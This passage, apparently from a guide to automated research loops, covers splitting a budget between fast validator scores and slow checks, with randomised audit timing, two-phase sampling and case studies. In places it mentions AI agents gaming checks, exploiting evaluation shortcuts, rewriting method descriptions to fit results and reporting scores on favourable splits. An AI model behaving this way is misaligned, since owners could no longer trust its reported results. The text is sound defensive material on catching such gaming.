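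A search can also respond to slow checks without any reasoning. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a large population whose members copy what works for others, so rule-breaking spreads or dies out according to its average payoff. A loop behaves similarly if it removes the candidates it catches, along with their descendants, and builds on the rest. Random edits will still sometimes exploit flaws, but the loop will build on those edits less often.

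A penalty has no effect if it arrives after the search has ended, or if each new agent starts without a record of earlier penalties. It also has little effect if the loop rejects one candidate but keeps rewarding the same trick in others.

A penalty can deter gaming only if it reaches the search, but it then also leaks information about the check. Over time, the search may learn which kinds of gaming go unnoticed. *SoL-Pi* (2026) instead describes a loop that keeps held-out test results from the search. The loop looks for ways to reduce the number of tokens a coding agent uses, and it freezes both the candidate and the acceptance rule before the test. Candidates that fail are rejected. Withholding the results protects the check but gives up any deterrent effect.

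### Remedies

Unpredictable timing makes it harder to prepare for a check, but the agent must also be unable to tell when the checks have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and an opponent who can count the inspections. With one inspection in ten weeks, one possible violation, and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the paper's formulas give each of the first nine weeks a 1 in 11 chance of inspection and the last week a 2 in 11 chance.

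If the inspector commits to this schedule, the opponent obeys the rule until the inspection happens, then breaks it safely. The violation fails only if the inspection falls in the last week, so it succeeds 82% of the time. A separate random draw for each promotion avoids this problem. If the hypothetical team gives each of its 20 weekly promotions a 5% chance of being checked, it still runs one check a week on average, though about 36% of weeks will have none. A check on Monday then doesn't make it safe to break the rule on Tuesday. The owner should let a program make the draws and follow them even after a long run of clean results, when skipping an audit is most tempting.

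Randomly timing a check doesn't help if the check can't recognise the shortcut. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and entirely new ones afterwards. New examples from the same source may contain the same shortcut, so it is better to have different people collect the data by a different procedure. A failure on the new data still needs an explanation, since a legitimate method can also depend on conditions that the new data lack.

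Agents can also change their account of a method to suit the result. Fixing the account before the result is known prevents this. In the August study, each agent had to write a short paper about its method before training the model. The system froze the text, and a monitor compared it with the code. Any later edit to the code required new approval. This process also gave the owner a record of what each agent had tried. But an agent can still describe a shortcut honestly, or rerun an approved method until it gets lucky.

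Researchers also benefit from committing to their hypotheses in advance. Askarbekuly and colleagues wrote down three before their second experiment. One of them, about how the agents would rank on the sealed recordings, was only half right, and for a reason they had not predicted. Without the written hypotheses, they could easily have persuaded themselves that they had expected the result.

Independent reproduction, with new random seeds or by fresh agents working from a short description, is good at catching lucky runs. But a shortcut will produce the same high score again on the same kind of data, so to catch shortcuts, the reproduction has to change the data or test how the method works.

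In the weak-to-strong study, an owner could replace the teacher's labels with random ones. If a method scores just as well with random labels, it is not learning from the teacher. It may still be legitimate, because the study allowed methods to draw on the student's own knowledge, so someone has to read the method before rejecting it. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than proposing them would have, although they expect both to become harder if agents optimise only for the score.

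## How to divide a budget between fast scores and slow checks

An owner with a fixed budget can give more candidates fast scores or run more slow checks, and the best split depends on the purpose. The owner needs slow checks on a random sample to estimate the average quality of everything the loop produces, but on the candidates with the highest fast scores to find the single best one.

### Estimating average quality

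**Two-phase sampling** estimates an average from many fast measurements and a few slow ones. Suppose a team scores 1,000 candidates with a fast validator, gets an average of 60, and runs the slow check on 15 of them chosen at random. Those 15 average 62 on the fast score and 55 on the slow check. Because their fast average is two points above the whole group's, 55 is probably too high an estimate for the group. Subtracting those two points gives an estimate of 53.

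With *N* fast scores and *n* slow checks, the estimate is

average *S* of the *n* + β × (average *F* of all *N* − average *F* of the *n*),

where β is the number of points by which the slow-check result typically rises for each extra point of fast score (1 in the example). If ρ is the correlation between the two tests, the best β gives a variance of

Var(*S*) × [(1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/*N*].

More fast scores shrink only the second term. To find the best split, write *r* for *n*/*N* and multiply the variance by the total cost, *n* × *c*_slow + *N* × *c*_fast. Only two terms of the product depend on *r*:

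*r* × ρ² × *c*_slow + (1 − ρ²) × *c*_fast / *r*.

The first rises with *r* and the second falls, and their sum is lowest when they are equal. The best ratio of slow to fast measurements is therefore

*r* = √((1 − ρ²)/ρ² × *c*_fast/*c*_slow).

The hypothetical team pays 1,000 times as much for a slow check as for a fast score, which gives:

| Correlation | Share of candidates to check | Share of spending on slow checks | Cost of the same precision, compared with slow checks alone |
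|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 94% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 98% | 78% |

The team would see a correlation of 0.5 if both tests had errors as large as the spread in real quality, as in the earlier examples. If the errors were a third as large, the correlation would be 0.9. The saving also depends on the relative cost of the two tests. If a slow check cost only four times as much as a fast score, the fast scores would save money only if the correlation were above 0.8.

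The team can't know ρ precisely. If ten checks show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. But a wrong guess adds little to the cost. A team that assumed 0.5 when the truth was 0.9 would pay about 11% more than necessary for the same precision, and the opposite mistake would add 3%. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) derives a split of the same form and recommends using a pilot sample to estimate the variances before dividing the rest of the budget.

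Under the formula, the team would spend its current $4,000 a week scoring about 123 candidates and checking two. That would be a bad way to run a research loop, because the team also uses the fast scores to guide the search. The formula applies only to money spent purely on measurement. When the team has already paid for the fast scores as part of the search, it only has to decide how many slow checks to add.

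The fast score also helps less with promoted candidates, because their fast scores are all similar. If the errors are normal, a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates falls to about 0.57 among the top 2%, and a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.19.

#### Prediction-powered inference

**Prediction-powered inference** is the modern form of two-phase sampling, with a machine-learning model supplying the cheap measurements. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives how often to collect expensive ratings on a given budget. Its formula matches the one above once the owner has rescaled the fast score to predict the slow result as well as possible.

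They also derive a rule that is more likely to check some examples than others. Each example's chance of getting an expensive rating rises in proportion to the expected size of the cheap rating's error, and the rule always checks the most doubtful examples. Weighting then removes the bias from this uneven checking, as in the section on detecting drift.

In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. A small language model gave the cheap ratings, and ten judgements from a larger one stood in for the expensive rating. The rule reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have needed. That result relied on settings learned from comparisons of other models. Without such data, they collected expensive ratings for the first 200 examples to estimate the settings, and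 the overall improvement was smaller. At one check a week, the hypothetical team would need almost four years to collect 200. Checking at a fixed random rate is more practical for the team, and it also did well in the paper's experiments.

An owner with several fast validators can combine them. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds the best mixture of tests for a given budget. As the budget grows, it moves from tests that use few resources to more accurate ones that use more.

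### Finding the best candidate

When the aim is to find the best candidate, the main danger is a fast score that is biased towards some candidates. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when a judge model has such a bias, no number of its scores can guarantee finding the best candidate. In the paper's simulation, choosing by the judge's scores alone never found it. The simulation had this bias by design, so the result doesn't show how often real judges fail.

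**Multi-fidelity search** tests candidates at several levels of cost and accuracy. Its simplest form is **successive halving**, which drops the weakest candidates at each level and spends the savings on the rest. *PriorBand* (2023) gives an example with levels of 3, 9, 27 and 81 units, which could be passes through the training data. The search keeps a third of the candidates at each level (despite the name):

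1. Train 27 candidates for 3 passes each.
2. Train the best nine for 9 passes.
3. Train the best three for 27 passes.
4. Train the winner for 81 passes.

Each level uses 81 passes, so the whole search uses 324. Training all 27 candidates in full would use 2,187.

The method works only if early rankings mostly agree with later ones, as the review *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) points out. A candidate that learns slowly but would end up best is eliminated early. The opposite can also happen, and the small batch sizes that helped in autoresearch's five-minute runs probably have an early advantage that would disappear in a longer run. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, compares successive halving on two groups of learning algorithms and reports that successive halving chose significantly worse models from the group whose curves often cross.

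*Hyperband* (2016) hedges against this by running successive halving several times with different starting levels. In the example, a second round would start at 9 passes and a third at 27, with fewer candidates each time. This protects some slow starters, but it spends money on long runs that were unnecessary if the early rankings were reliable.

#### A reversed ranking

Sharma and Lau (2026), in *AutoQResearch*, report a clear reversal in a loop that configures algorithms for quantum computers. The task was to find the largest set of points in a network with no two of them connected. The score is the shortfall from the best possible answer, so lower is better. A quick test used two networks and a full test used five:

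| Network size | Candidate | Quick test | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | A | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 16 points | B | 0.063 | 0.250 |
| 16 points | Baseline | 0.604 | 0.581 |
| 32 points | C | 0.225 | 0.292 |
| 32 points | D | 0.325 | 0.450 |
| 32 points | E | 0.667 | 0.247 |

The quick test would have chosen A and C, while the full test chose B and E. Candidate E came last of three in the quick test, so a rule that kept only the leader would have discarded it.

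This doesn't prove that E is better than C, because their full-test scores are close and come from only five networks. E's quick scores on two networks add up to 1.33, while its full-test scores on five add up to 1.24, so the tests must have differed in more than the number of networks. They may have used different networks, or the scores may have varied between runs. Either way, the quick ranking was a poor reason to reject a candidate. The whole search took 17 proposals and about 4.1 hours of simulation, so an extra full test was practical.

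### Adaptive proxy evaluation

Successive halving starts with a fixed list of candidates, but a research loop keeps generating new ones. Early in a search, a rough test is often enough because the candidates differ a lot. Later candidates are variations on the best one so far, and only a more precise test can tell them apart.

*Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* (Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) proposes a test that becomes longer and more accurate as the search converges. A program outside the agent adjusts the test and evaluates every candidate under identical conditions, using shorter training or less data than a full run.

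They built this into *MLEvolve* (2026), a system that searches a graph of candidate programs and gradually moves from exploring to refining. The original system has a weak final step because, according to *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), it submits the program with the best reported validation score without re-ranking the top programs. A language model extracts that score from the program's output, and each program can define its own validation.

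The test task came from MLE-bench, a benchmark of Kaggle competitions, and was to predict the air pressure in a ventilator. One run reached a mean absolute error of 0.1354 within 12 hours, which Baskaran and colleagues say is better than all previous methods. It needed no pilot runs or settings specific to the task. But with one run on one task, we can't separate the effect of the adaptive test from luck or the strength of the underlying system. An owner who copies the idea should rescore the champion whenever the test changes, because scores from a short and a long test are not comparable.

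The evidence for identical conditions is stronger than the evidence for rising accuracy. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran their system on 30 Kaggle competitions with and without a fixed, hidden evaluation. When agents reported their own scores on splits they chose, the system's average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the fixed evaluation, it was 71.8 and 76.0. The standard errors are around 4 points, so the difference between the two setups is unlikely to be chance. It therefore makes sense to spend money on making the fast scores comparable before spending it on more of them.

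### Search, selection and confirmation

A slow check that helped to choose a candidate can't also serve as an untouched audit of it, because selection on noise probably inflated the result. The budget therefore needs three parts:

| Part | Which candidates | Question | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | All of them | Which ideas look promising? | They guide the loop |
| Selection | The leaders on the fast score | Which finalist is best? | They choose the winner |
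| Confirmation | The winner and the starting program | How large is the real improvement? | They decide whether to use the winner |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues used 80% of their labelled data for training, 10% for search and 10% for selection, and kept each competition's test set for confirmation. Choosing the final program on the selection data instead of the search data made little difference, so their agents had not overfitted much. They could learn this only because they had not used the test set for search or selection.

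When a slow check consists of many separately priced labels, an owner can also save money on selection. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) describes a method that first buys labels for the questions that best distinguish the competing models. On 23 datasets, the method identified the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. Because these questions are chosen to separate the models, they are a biased sample for measuring the selected model's average quality, so confirmation requires a different set of labels.

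### An allocation for the hypothetical team

The team has $40,000 to spend over ten weeks. Suppose it sets aside $10,000 for confirmation and divides the other $30,000 between search and selection. As before, real quality and the errors of both tests have standard deviations of 1 point. Half of the variance in the fast validator's error comes from noise that changes on a rerun, and the other half comes from error that stays the same.

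The next table shows roughly how much better the final choice really is than the average candidate. The last column includes the scoring fault described earlier, which gives one candidate in 1,000 an extra 10 points every time.

| Use of the $30,000 | Real lead, normal errors | Real lead, with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| More candidates: score 15,000 once | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| More repeats: score 7,500 twice | 2.9 | 1.0 |
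| More checks: score 2,000 once and check the best 13 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| A mixture: score 5,000 once and check the best ten | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Targeted repeats: score 4,000 once, rerun the best 100 ten times each and check the best ten of those | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| A better fast validator: spend $10,000 to halve the persistent error, then score 10,000 once | 3.0 | 1.2 |

With normal errors, how the budget is spent hardly matters. Slow checks are worth running because they catch faults that reruns repeat. Improving the validator gives the highest lead, but only if the repair also removes the fault, and nobody can be sure of that without a slow check. Later searches also benefit from the better validator.

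Targeted repeats are probably the best choice here. They cost only $2,000 because the team reruns only the few candidates that might win. Ten checks are enough because only about four of the 4,000 candidates trigger the fault. If one in 100 did, there would be about 40 such candidates for the ten places, and the team should repair the validator as soon as the first few checks fail.

Under this plan, the winner's slow-check result will be about 1.3 points too high on average, because it is the best of ten noisy results. A real lead of 2.9 points would look like 4.2. The remaining $10,000 would pay for five new checks of the winner on data not used to choose it. If the errors in these checks are independent and the team already has a good measurement of the starting program, the checks would measure the lead to within about 0.9 points.

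The plan leaves no money for random audits during the search. A team that also wants early warning of drift could check five finalists instead of ten and spend the other $10,000 on a random check every second week. But the faulty candidates would then often make up most of the five finalists.

### How Meta spent its budget

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a much larger campaign at Meta, in which Claude Opus 4.8 proposed changes to a model that ranks search suggestions. In 31 days, the loop completed 1,097 candidate runs on 64 GPUs each, with a median time of 3.5 hours. The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.1 million at nanochat's rate. One A/B test then compared the final model with the existing one. Search volume rose by 0.23% (± 0.15 percentage points).

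The engineers had first improved the fast validator. An earlier version of the loop optimised a score based on clicks, which mostly rewarded easy predictions and did not reliably match users' behaviour. The new score gave 70% of its weight to what people did after clicking. The team changed the search at the same time, so nobody can say how much the new score contributed. The new score still did not account for page load time, which the A/B test showed had increased.

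The loop also used 155 runs as repeats to measure the noise in training. In each round, it compared about seven candidates with one repeat and accepted any that beat it by more than 0.0005, the average difference in past repeats. If this is the average absolute difference between identical runs, and the noise is normal, a useless change would pass about 21% of the time. The loop accepted 29.6% of its candidates, so many of the 325 accepted changes may be worthless. An unlucky repeat also makes every candidate in its round look better.

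Doubling the threshold would cut the false acceptances to about 6%, but it would also reject small real gains. Replacing one or two candidates in each round with repeats would reduce false acceptances without rejecting those gains. For judge models, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) develops a related rule that gives more repeats to the answers whose scores vary most.

Fewer candidates would probably have been enough. Li and colleagues report that the loop found its best model well before the end. The money for the later rounds could have paid for another online test partway through.

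### The cost of delay

While a slow check is running, the owner can either pause the loop or let it build on a candidate that may turn out to be bad. Suppose the check takes *d* weeks and fails with probability *p*. Pausing costs *d* weeks of search whatever the result. Continuing costs nothing if the candidate passes. If it fails, the owner loses up to *d* weeks of work and needs another *u* weeks to undo the damage. Continuing is better on average when

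*p* × (*d* + *u*) < *d*.

Suppose a check takes two weeks and has a 30% chance of failure, and a failure would require a week of repairs. Pausing the search during the check loses two weeks. Continuing loses three weeks if the check fails, or 0.9 weeks on average. With these durations, the team should pause only if the chance of failure is above two thirds. This rule applies only to continuing the search, and a candidate that could lose money or harm someone should stay out of use until its check is complete.

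The owner could also divide the machines between the new champion and the old one. Half of the work is then wasted whatever the result, while continuing with the new champion alone wastes an expected 30%. Dividing the machines makes sense mainly when losing all of the work would be unacceptable.

Long checks can overlap. If the team starts a three-month paper-trading test every week, it gets a result every week once the first test ends. But each result is about a rule from 13 weeks earlier, and the loop has promoted about 260 candidates since then.

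Adding machines doesn't fully make up for late feedback. In experiments by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a single GPU reached an average percentile rank of 63.5 after 72 hours. Eight GPUs reached 65.2 when their agents started from scratch each time, and 76.0 when the agents built on each other's results. Most of the benefit came from using earlier results to choose later candidates, which a loop can't do until those results arrive.

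When a check fails, the owner has to deal with the bad candidate's descendants, as after a drift alarm. The owner also has to recheck candidates that the loop rejected in the meantime, because real improvements may have failed to beat a champion's inflated fast score. Any list of failed ideas that the agent consults needs rechecking for the same reason.

Good records make this work much easier. Meta's loop saved every accepted change as a separate version of the code, along with its hypothesis, scores and training run, so engineers can rebuild the model one change at a time. The loop once reversed one of its changes after 18 later experiments showed that it did harm, but Li and colleagues say it did not do this consistently.
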